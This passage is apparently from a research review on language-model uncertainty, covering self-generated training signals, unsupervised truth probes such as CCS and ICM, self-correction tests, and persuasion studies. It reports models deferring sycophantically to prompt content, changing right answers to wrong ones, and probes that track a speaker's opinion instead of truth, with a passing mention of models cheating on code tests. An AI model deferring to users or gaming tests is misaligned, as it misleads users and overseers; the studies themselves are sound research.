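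One of Hu and colleagues' cases shows why the gold answer matters. The question was whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. The search returned a page about a Crowded House song called "Instinct", the model wrongly answered no, and the search received a reward of −0.915. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in uncertainty, but the negative reward shows only that the correct answer became less probable. With natural logarithms, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 50% to 20% would give −0.916, and the entropy would drop from 1 bit to 0.72. The model could therefore have become more certain of its wrong answer, while the reward, which is calculated from the gold answer, still correctly penalised the search.

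The reward can also be positive when the model searches well but answers incorrectly. When asked who plays the hitman in *The Hitman's Bodyguard*, the model found pages that pointed to Samuel L. Jackson but answered Gary Oldman. A reward based only on the final answer would have been zero, but the model received 0.808 for its search.

With this reward, a model with three billion parameters averaged 34.6% on seven sets of factual questions, compared with 29.9% when Hu and colleagues set the weight on information gain to zero. The size of the gain is uncertain because scores varied irregularly across the five positive weights they tried, from 30.4% at a weight of 0.8 to 34.6% at 0.6. All five weights produced higher scores than a weight of zero, but the average gain was 2.3 points, about half the gain at the best weight.

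### A bonus for surprising answers

In ordinary training with gold labels, a model may settle early on one way of solving problems and stop trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), add a bonus for answers that the model itself finds improbable,

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ),

where π(oₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t, and T is the number of tokens. This is exactly the average log-probability reward with its sign reversed. Rewarded alone, it would favour gibberish, so Dai and colleagues cap it at a fraction of the reward r from the gold label. The total is

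r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB),

where ω, κ and α are constants or follow a fixed schedule.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 2. A correct answer with B = 0.1 then scores 1.1, and a more surprising one with B = 0.3 scores 1.3. Wrong answers with the same B values score −0.9 and −0.7, so confident mistakes score lowest. A wrong answer can't score above −0.5, however improbable it is.

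Dai and colleagues also tried a second bonus for models trained with a critic, a network that predicts the reward. They gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different sample of the data, and gave the model the bonus where the heads disagreed. This resembles the disagreement among forward models in exploring agents, except that the heads predict whether an answer will earn a reward.

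On Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus for improbable answers raised the average score on four maths benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%, and using sixteen critic heads raised the average for another training method from 46.5% to 48.6%. The first bonus helped only if it shrank during training, and the average stayed at 48.2% when its strength was constant. The gain of 2.5 points on each of the two AIME exams is less than one extra correct answer out of 30.

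The researchers also tracked the probability the model assigned to its answers. Early in ordinary gold-label training, it assigned higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, but this difference gradually vanished, which they call "calibration collapse". With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training, so low confidence remains a useful warning of error even if the model isn't calibrated. The collapse means that correct labels alone don't preserve that warning, because they reward a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer.

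### What supplies the answer

All these designs use uncertainty to direct training, but they resolve it differently. Like R-Zero, *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a model invent its own tasks. The tasks are in computer code, and an environment outside the model validates each one and supplies the reference solution, according to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025).

| Design | What directs training | What supplies the answer |
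|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A split among the solver's answers | The solver's majority vote |
| Selvendran and Zhang | The same, plus disagreement among three solvers | A majority vote |
| Hu and colleagues | The effect of a search on the probability of the right answer | Retrieved text, with gold answers to score it |
| Dai and colleagues | Improbable answers, or disagreement among critic heads | Gold labels |
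| *Absolute Zero* | Tasks from which the model can learn | A code environment |

Only the two designs that rely on voting can turn a shared mistake into a training label. The others risk confabulation less, but Hu and Dai and their colleagues need an answer key, which was supposed to be unnecessary under the original claim. *Absolute Zero* avoids needing one by using only tasks that a computer can check. Even then, the computer checks the answer better than it checks whether the task was a good choice. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools on tasks they invent, reports rare cases in which small models passed the automatic checks with tasks that taught the solver little. Self-play with weaker models also tended to stop improving within a few rounds.

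### Short runs, mostly in mathematics

R-Zero's decline appeared only after several rounds, so a gain from one round, such as the one Selvendran and Zhang report, is weak evidence about whether a drive can keep improving a model. Hu and colleagues trained for 300 steps, and Dai and colleagues got their main results from one small model.

Differences in testing also make the gains hard to compare. Before any training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 68.2% on MATH problems in Huang's tests, 43.5% in Selvendran and Zhang's and 23.1% in Dai's. Its knowledge of mathematics was the same each time, so prompts, scoring rules and the model's ability to finish an answer in the expected form must account for much of the gap.

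Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a solver that works alone, because the solver can sometimes derive what it doesn't know. It can't work out where an obscure band was formed by reasoning. Huang and colleagues limit their claim to subjects where answers are objectively right or wrong, but objectivity is not enough if the solver has no way to reach the answer. A more direct test would start with questions that a model answers confidently but wrongly, and count how many it corrects. Average benchmark scores can rise without any of those answers changing, and R-Zero's filter keeps most such questions out of training.

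## Using consistency to find what a model knows

A language model can represent a fact internally and still write something false, for instance because it learned to imitate people who get that fact wrong. Taking a vote among its answers would repeat the falsehood, but its internal activity might reveal the fact. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed searching that activity for a logically consistent signal, without using labels that mark the correct answers. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and they argued that few things a model represents, other than truth, would follow this rule.

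The search doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't train the model to be confidently wrong. The danger is that researchers will mistake a consistent signal for truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

The method of Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
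2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone doesn't distinguish the two groups.
4. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

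L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises a lack of confidence. For the question about cats, the loss could take these values:

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
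| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could earn a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything if there were no confidence term, or by calling every text false if there were no consistency term. With both terms, a perfect score requires calling one statement true and its negation false, but the score is the same whether the probe calls "cats are mammals" or "cats are not mammals" true.

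The loss therefore can't determine which of the probe's outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations on each test set and kept the more accurate one. This requires gold labels, but they also sketch a way to decide without them.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any general preference for one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with a series of wrong answers misled only one model. Its direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have represented the right answers internally while giving wrong ones. However, Burns and colleagues note that a series of *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model instead.

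### A probe for bananas

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions a banana, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. Every pair would then match one of the last two rows of the table, so the loss would be zero. This probe would be perfectly consistent and confident, yet it would answer yes to "Are bananas mammals?" and no to "Are cats mammals?"

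Subtracting the averages doesn't rule out such a probe. If half the questions mention a banana, the probe's average output is 0.5 for both the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, so it isn't just detecting the last word.

Probes that output probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 have the same problem. The consistency term equals (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², so swapping p⁺ and p⁻ changes neither term of the loss. Reversing any probe's answers to any set of questions therefore leaves its loss the same. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar general result for a slightly corrected version of the loss.

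These proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them. A simple probe may not be able to compute the property, or the model may represent truth so prominently that training finds a probe for truth first. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

In the first, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS was supposed to detect whether each review was positive, but its accuracy fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word every time. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data, which ignore consistency, also identified the word.

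As a more realistic distraction, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, a character it described as an expert on reviews. The researchers assigned her opinion at random, and the probes mostly predicted it instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word attributed to Alice matched the word at the end of the text, which would give the same result as tracking her opinion.

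In a third experiment, the final question didn't include Alice's opinion. The examples before it showed her classifying texts correctly, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while the two standard methods mostly gave the right one.

### Is truth the most prominent feature?

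CCS often works on ordinary data, and the best reply to the banana proof is that truth may be the most prominent consistent feature in such data. Burns and colleagues had some evidence for this. CCS sometimes did well with a single pair of texts, and a probe trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across tasks, including ones with quite different labels. A simpler method, taking the direction in which the paired activations differed most, gave 70.1%.

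That last result supports the idea that truth is prominent, but it also suggests that consistency contributes little, because the simpler method does almost as well without it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the most prominent feature could be knowledge, but they object that no argument guarantees it and that prominence depends on the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did better when the prompt included instructions to take questions literally and avoid myths. A researcher without gold labels could not have known which prompt to trust.

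Burns has also suggested that if only a few features are consistent, one could list them all and work out which represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. Requiring features to follow stricter rules of logic would exclude the banana feature, but probably not the beliefs of a sensible person who is wrong.

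Another fix is to remove distracting features before looking for truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the texts, and the next most prominent may still not be truth. It instead groups similar activations and subtracts each group's own average. This can remove the effect of an added word that splits the data into clear groups, but it works only if the distracting feature forms such groups and truth does not.

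### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that logical consistency alone is too weak and add a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of true-or-false labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. For examples x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, the score is

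U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I,

where I counts logical contradictions and α is a constant, usually between 20 and 50. The first part is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea. If most of the solutions labelled true are correct pieces of arithmetic, the model expects the next correct one to be true as well.

No computer could try every set of labels, so ICM builds one up gradually:

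1. Label eight examples at random.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent alternatives for both and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with a small probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The search can revisit old labels, so it recovers from most bad starts. When all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

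Wen and colleagues then trained or prompted Llama models with the finished labels. A comparison with CCS and with labels from outside the model gives these accuracies:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| Is this answer from TruthfulQA true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement each) |
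| Which blog post did a man write? | | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) |

On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the model had picked up something that human labellers could not have taught it. Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model built from ICM labels and the other with one built from human labels. The two did equally well on average, though the ICM version was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models judged them, so this comparison doesn't test whether either assistant was more truthful.

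### The labelling that consistency should exclude

Labels are easy to predict if they are all the same. Suppose there are 100 examples in 50 contradictory pairs. If every label is "true", the model might predict each one with 99% confidence, and the logarithms of those probabilities add up to −1. If the labels are correct but harder to predict, at 80% each, the sum is −22. The same weakness led models trained on majority votes to answer 1 to every question.

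The penalty for contradictions is meant to rule out constant labels, but the formula gives it too little weight. With α = 50, constant labels score −50 for predictability and lose another 100 for contradictions (the formula counts each pair twice). Their total of −150 is still far higher than the correct labels' score of about −1,116. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U left many contradictions, so the search repairs them directly in step 3. Without the consistency requirement, the search almost always ended in constant labels on the comparisons of replies, but rarely on TruthfulQA.

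Some consistency rules exclude more labellings than others. When two replies are compared, exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" should be true, so giving every claim the same label breaks the rule. In maths, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true, so labelling every solution false is still allowed.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method could not succeed. They generated pairs of poems, counted the one containing the word "sun" as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the word "sun". The right answer was a private preference that the model could not have worked out by thinking. The method faces a harder case when the right answer is a fact but the model finds some other pattern easier to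 recognise.

### Simpler methods and leaked labels

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined why ICM did so well. They found that much of the gain came from showing the model what the task looked like. Putting examples with *random* labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many examples with gold labels. A method that used the model's labels from one round as examples for the next, and removed contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of it.

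The small training sets also made the unsupervised methods look more competitive. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to 30,000, training on gold labels gained roughly 10 points. Unsupervised training mostly gained less or nothing, and in some runs accuracy collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Keeping the labels fixed from the start of training prevented the collapse, as it did in the majority-vote experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, but the larger sets still brought no improvement. This is probably because large gold sets teach the model something new, whereas training on its own labels only brings out what it already knows.

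The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency check there relied on the gold labels. It forced answers to the same question to share a label if their gold labels matched, and to have opposite labels otherwise. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all false answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. Once a model labels London false, the check forces it to label Rome and Moscow false too. The 90.9% is therefore not a purely unsupervised score.

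Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On the comparisons of replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with gold labels could have stopped the search at the peak, but the method is meant for people who don't have them.

### Tests with a stronger distraction

The usual benchmarks have three convenient properties. Truth is the most prominent difference between examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. For *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built data sets that each lack one of these properties. They tested CCS, repeated prompting with the model's own labels, and several other methods on Llama models. They did not run ICM,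 but in earlier tests repeated prompting had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's.

To make truth less prominent, researchers changed one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. For most methods, writing that solution in a different tense lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, and adding punctuation lowered it by less than 5. Saying that a character agreed with the solution lowered it by more than 10. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than they matched the facts.

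The methods also did poorly when the training set was uneven. Canavan and colleagues asked them to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. Guessing would put the safe sequence first half the time, and no method that learned from these sets did so more than 75% of the time. The best result, 87%, came from a probe trained instead on gold labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and only with the larger of two models.

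To test questions without an answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. All the unsupervised methods were about equally confident about both, even those that judged the maths well. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is artificial, but the CCS loss makes the result unsurprising, because it penalises a probability of 0.5 whether or not the question has an answer.

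Combining many probes or adding gold labels from an easy task helped in some cases, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed. If someone used these methods to detect conduct that people can't recognise as illegal, they would have no gold labels with which to discover that the probe had learned to detect something else.

### What consistency rules out

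If a model labels both "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" as true, we can tell without an answer key that at least one label is wrong. Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements in two opposed pairs. The statements in one pair disagree about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and those in the other disagree about whether writing correct code or cheating on its tests is more harmless. There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false, and requiring exactly one true statement in each pair rules out 12 of them.

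Four labellings remain. One approves of honesty but not correct code, and another approves of correct code but not honesty. The model would find these two harder to predict. The other two are exact opposites, and logical consistency doesn't favour either. ICM chooses between them because the model has already learned from its training text what "harmless" means. With 100 unrelated pairs, the rule would still leave 2¹⁰⁰ labellings. Links between questions would exclude more of them, but a coherent set of false beliefs would also be consistent with those links.

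*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of where the choice comes from. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability the model gives the whole set, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. The most coherent set is the one with the shortest description under the model, which is close to how Chater and Loewenstein measure what makes sense to people. According to Qiu and colleagues, methods such as ICM optimise coherence or something close to it, and the supervision they seem to lack comes from what the model already learned from its training text.

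Their main theorem covers learning from some gold labels plus many unlabelled questions. If the model closely matches the process that generates the true answers, preferring coherent answers gives the best guaranteed minimum accuracy among methods that favour short descriptions. For learning with no gold labels, they offer a conjecture. The theorem's condition also implies that the approach can fail when the match is poor. Suppose a model gives the true set of answers a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, and gives 2⁻³⁵ to a set that follows a popular misconception throughout. Neither set contains a contradiction, so a search for coherence will select the misconception, which the model rates as 32 times more probable.

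## Tests of released models: rechecking answers and meeting contradiction

A released language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so uncertainty or conflict can change only what it writes next. If resolving conflict tends to lead to the truth, a model should be right more often after it rechecks its answers or is shown evidence against them. To test this, researchers have to count both the mistakes the model fixes and the correct answers it changes to wrong ones, because a model that readily revises its answers will do some of each.

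### Asking for a second look

Several early papers reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on models from that year. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with its own feedback in view, for up to two rounds of review. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

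| Model and questions | First answer | After review, with gold labels | After two reviews, without gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, linked facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, linked facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

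Without gold labels, accuracy fell in all six comparisons. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 dropped to 38.1% after one review, so it must have changed at least 460 right answers out of 1,221 to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that set often look relevant, and that asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards another option.

The results with gold labels come from the same procedure as the earlier positive papers, and that procedure has a serious flaw. The researchers compared each answer with the gold label and stopped the review as soon as the two matched, so a model could correct an error but never change a right answer to a wrong one. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had ignored its own feedback and, whenever it was wrong, guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried, two rounds would have fixed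 half the errors. Accuracy would have risen from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the reported 89.7%.

Without labels, a review helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, c the share of wrong answers that the review corrects and d the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ad.

GPT-4 got 95.5% of the maths questions right at first. Correcting half of its errors would have added 2.25 points, but changing 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled that gain. The more accurate a model is, the better it has to be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones for a review to raise its score. GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its maths answers over two reviews. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and its score fell by 1.2 points.

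The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to report any serious problems, its maths accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one review. When they asked it to verify its answer and explain, accuracy fell only to 91.0%, or one question in 200. A later study, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), instructs the model to keep its original logic if the critique found no errors. This should prevent some needless changes but still relies on the critique being right.

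Huang and colleagues found two further problems in the earlier work. One method had given the model fuller instructions during the review than in the original request. When the researchers put those instructions in the original request, the first answers scored 81.8% on a writing task, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. Another method had several copies of a model debate their answers. With nine responses per maths question, debate scored 83.0%, while a simple majority vote over the same number scored 88.2%.

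### The same mistake in someone else's words

Newer models reason at length before they answer, and some of them often stop and correct themselves. A model that leaves an error alone may not know better, or may know better and carry on regardless. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a faulty solution. In the other, the faulty solution appeared as the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defined the blind spot as

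1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models not trained in long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths it was 97%, meaning the model reached the right answer only 3% as often when the mistake seemed to be its own as when it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

Reasoning models mostly did much better. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions recovered from 91.6% of the maths errors in its own reply and 88.9% of those in the user's message. The eight-billion-parameter version recovered from 59.9% of its own maths errors and 69.2% of the user's. Its gap was much wider on trivial questions, where it recovered from 46.2% of its own errors and 90.6% of the user's.

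Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot of the 14 ordinary models by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B got 11.7% right without the word and 86.8% with it, slightly more than the 84.3% it scored in reasoning mode. So in most of these cases the model could have fixed the mistake but didn't try. However, every solution in the benchmark contains an error, so a model would lose nothing by doubting everything. In ordinary use, most of what it doubted might be right, and the 2023 results show how harmful doubting correct answers can be.

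The injected errors may also overstate the problem in practice. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as the user's mistakes. The models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. In the other cases, they may not have known how to fix the mistake.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the median answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. An experiment on two small models supports the view that a model treats its own turn differently from the user's. Tsui measured how the models' internal activity differed when the same error appeared in the user's message and in the model's reply. When Tsui then shifted the activity after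 an error in the reply towards the pattern for a user's error, the models generally corrected themselves more often. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

A contradiction between what a model knows and what it has just written does not seem to be enough to trigger a correction, because ordinary models should otherwise have caught many more of these errors. Noticing a conflict also doesn't guarantee a better answer. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark built from rebus puzzles, notes that a model may fail to think of a better hypothesis, or may think of one and not adopt it. The benchmark restarts the model from the moment of conflict, with or without its earlier reasoning and with or without a separate search for other hypotheses.

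### Contrary evidence on twelve health claims

A model that reviews its own answer gets no new information, but a user or a document can contradict it with something new. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) treat this conflict as cognitive dissonance and distinguish three outcomes: the model may move towards the new claim (persuasion), move further away from it (backfire) or keep its position (immunity).

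The researchers chose twelve claims about health. Four were clearly false, such as the claim that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA. Four were overstated, and four were reasonable but stated in absolute terms. Each of four models rated its agreement with every claim on a seven-point scale and then wrote a counterclaim to its own position. The researchers showed the model its earlier rating and reasoning together with the counterclaim, which they attributed to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO). They also made up one of four kinds of evidence for the counterclaim, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial of 8,200. The model then rated the original claim again.

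With s₀ and s₁ for the ratings before and after, and a and e for the grades of authority and evidence from 1 to 4, the score is

TE = d(s₁ − s₀)/(a × e),

where d is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means persuasion. These are the averages:

| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Absolute claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
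| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Most of the models shifted towards agreeing with the clearly false claims, although they rarely, if ever, came to endorse them. Qi and Lerman conclude that the models were immune on these claims and open to persuasion on the others, but dividing by a × e makes movement in response to strong evidence look tiny. A one-point move scores 1 after the Reddit user's pilot study and 0.06 after the WHO's trial. A model that moved one point in all sixteen combinations would average 0.27, almost exactly Llama's score on the clearly false claims. Qi and Lerman also report that attributing the counterclaim to the WHO moved average ratings of those claims by one to two points towards agreement.

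Backfire was rare. Of the 48 averages, one for each pairing of model and claim, only five were negative, and all five were small. The paper's appendix nevertheless describes strong backfire, including a score of −6.00 for Llama on stretching before exercise. The corrected average for that claim is +1.49. The appendix apparently counts any fall in agreement as backfire, even when the model agreed at first and the counterclaim was meant to make it disagree.

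When a model was persuaded on a clearly false claim, it moved away from the truth. Thirteen of the sixteen average changes were in that direction, three rounded to zero and none were towards firmer rejection. Qi and Lerman did not define a correct rating for the other eight claims, so we can't tell how many of those revisions were improvements. Some counterclaims were worse than the originals. For example, Qwen's counterclaim to the idea that 10,000 steps a day bring no extra benefit was that they significantly *raise* the risk of cardiovascular death compared with 7,500.

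Some of the persuasion may only reflect unstable initial ratings, which varied most for the claims about the ketogenic diet and ice baths. Without those two claims, Qwen's average fell from 0.17 to 0.08 on the overstated claims and from 0.14 to 0.04 on the absolute ones. In one of the oddest results, Qwen's rating of the diet claim moved by 3.3 points after the Reddit user's pilot study and hardly at all after the WHO's trial.

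### Uncertainty before and after the conflict

Qi and Lerman could read the probabilities that Qwen and Llama assigned to the seven ratings. They calculated how far each model's stated confidence exceeded the concentration of those probabilities, and how much the entropy changed when they showed the model the counterclaim. They call the first measure miscalibration, although it does not involve accuracy.

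In Qwen, the gap correlated with the size of the score at 0.18. In Llama, the change in entropy correlated with it at 0.19. Each explains less than 4% of the variation. Qi and Lerman see two different profiles, with the gap mattering for Qwen and the entropy change for Llama. Their rank correlations weaken this reading, because by that measure the entropy change has the stronger association in both models (0.33 for Qwen and 0.26 for Llama).

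The change in entropy did not indicate whether the model had changed its position or kept it. Qwen became more certain about both the ice-bath claim and a claim about glasses that block blue light, with normalised entropy falling by 0.22 on each. Its ratings moved towards the counterclaim on average for ice baths but hardly moved for the glasses. Llama sometimes became less certain, for instance about genetically modified food, where its entropy had started near zero.

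### Who makes the claim

People often describe a model that gives in to a user's mistaken belief as sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested this explanation by keeping the question and the wrong answer fixed and changing who endorsed the answer. An apparently credible outside source swayed the models far more often than the user's own belief did. For most models, a user's report that a tool had returned the wrong answer worked nearly as well as the tool's actual output. Deference to users therefore seems to be partly a general habit of treating whatever is in the prompt as evidence. Because the endorsed answer was always wrong, the experiment could measure only revisions away from the truth.

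The same tendency would produce correct revisions if the sources were right. A reader who couldn't check a report of a large trial from the WHO would have reason to change their answer after seeing it. The models in these tests also had only the text they were given, and the researchers had invented the evidence.

A study at Mount Sinai Health System in New York is less reassuring about medical claims than Qi and Lerman's work. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the study covered 20 models and more than three million queries, and found that even advanced models were susceptible to fabricated medical facts. Eyal Klang, one of its senior researchers, told HealthExec in *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* that a made-up recommendation in a hospital discharge note could go undetected and be repeated as standard care. Part of the difference may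 be that Qi and Lerman's prompt warned models that the new claim might conflict with their earlier assessment, while a false line in a discharge note comes with no such warning.

How models weigh evidence also depends on how it is presented. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models' updating in simulated trials was often close to Bayesian. But the probability of a conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order would not matter to a Bayesian. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that eight models' judgements about when an argument changes someone's belief agreed only slightly with human labels. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. All eight became more resistant to persuasion when the prompt cast them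 as observers instead of as the person whose belief was at stake.

Measuring correction properly requires questions with known answers and evidence on both sides. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) presents 920 health questions, each with an expert-verified answer and two documents that contradict each other. Researchers can use these to count how often a model corrects a wrong answer after reading the accurate document, and how often it abandons a right answer after reading the misleading one.

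### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In the remaining experiment, the conflict comes from an essay the model has written. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted essay experiments from research on human cognitive dissonance to GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated one about the normal distribution. They then told it to set the essay aside and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four questions about his leadership and his effect on Russia.

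In a first study of 150 conversations, the ratings moved strongly towards the essay's position. A second study used 900 conversations. In half the prompts, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they had more need of one kind. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
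|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two Putin essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it had one, so about three-quarters of the larger gap appeared without a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come simply from having a favourable or hostile essay earlier in the conversation. They argue that the additional effect of choice resembles human dissonance and suggests a functional counterpart to a sense of self, though they do not claim that GPT-4o is conscious. Essay quality doesn't seem to explain the effect of choice, which remained after the researchers adjusted for Claude 3.5's quality ratings of the 600 essays.

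Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that dissonance isn't needed to explain these results. They repeated the first study three times, and in some conditions supplied the essay themselves instead of having the model write it. The ratings shifted towards the essay either way. When the model hadn't written the essay, a conflict between its beliefs and its conduct can't explain the shift. But their experiments didn't vary choice, so they didn't test the more surprising result. On that point Cummins and colleagues argue only that small changes of wording often have large and unintuitive effects on a model's output. The two requests did differ in more than the offer of a choice, since only one included an explanation of what the researchers needed.

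They also argue that all text in a conversation influences the model regardless of who wrote it. That is too strong, because the models Tsui tested responded differently to identical errors depending on whose turn contained them. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance. They add that new data undermine the objection.

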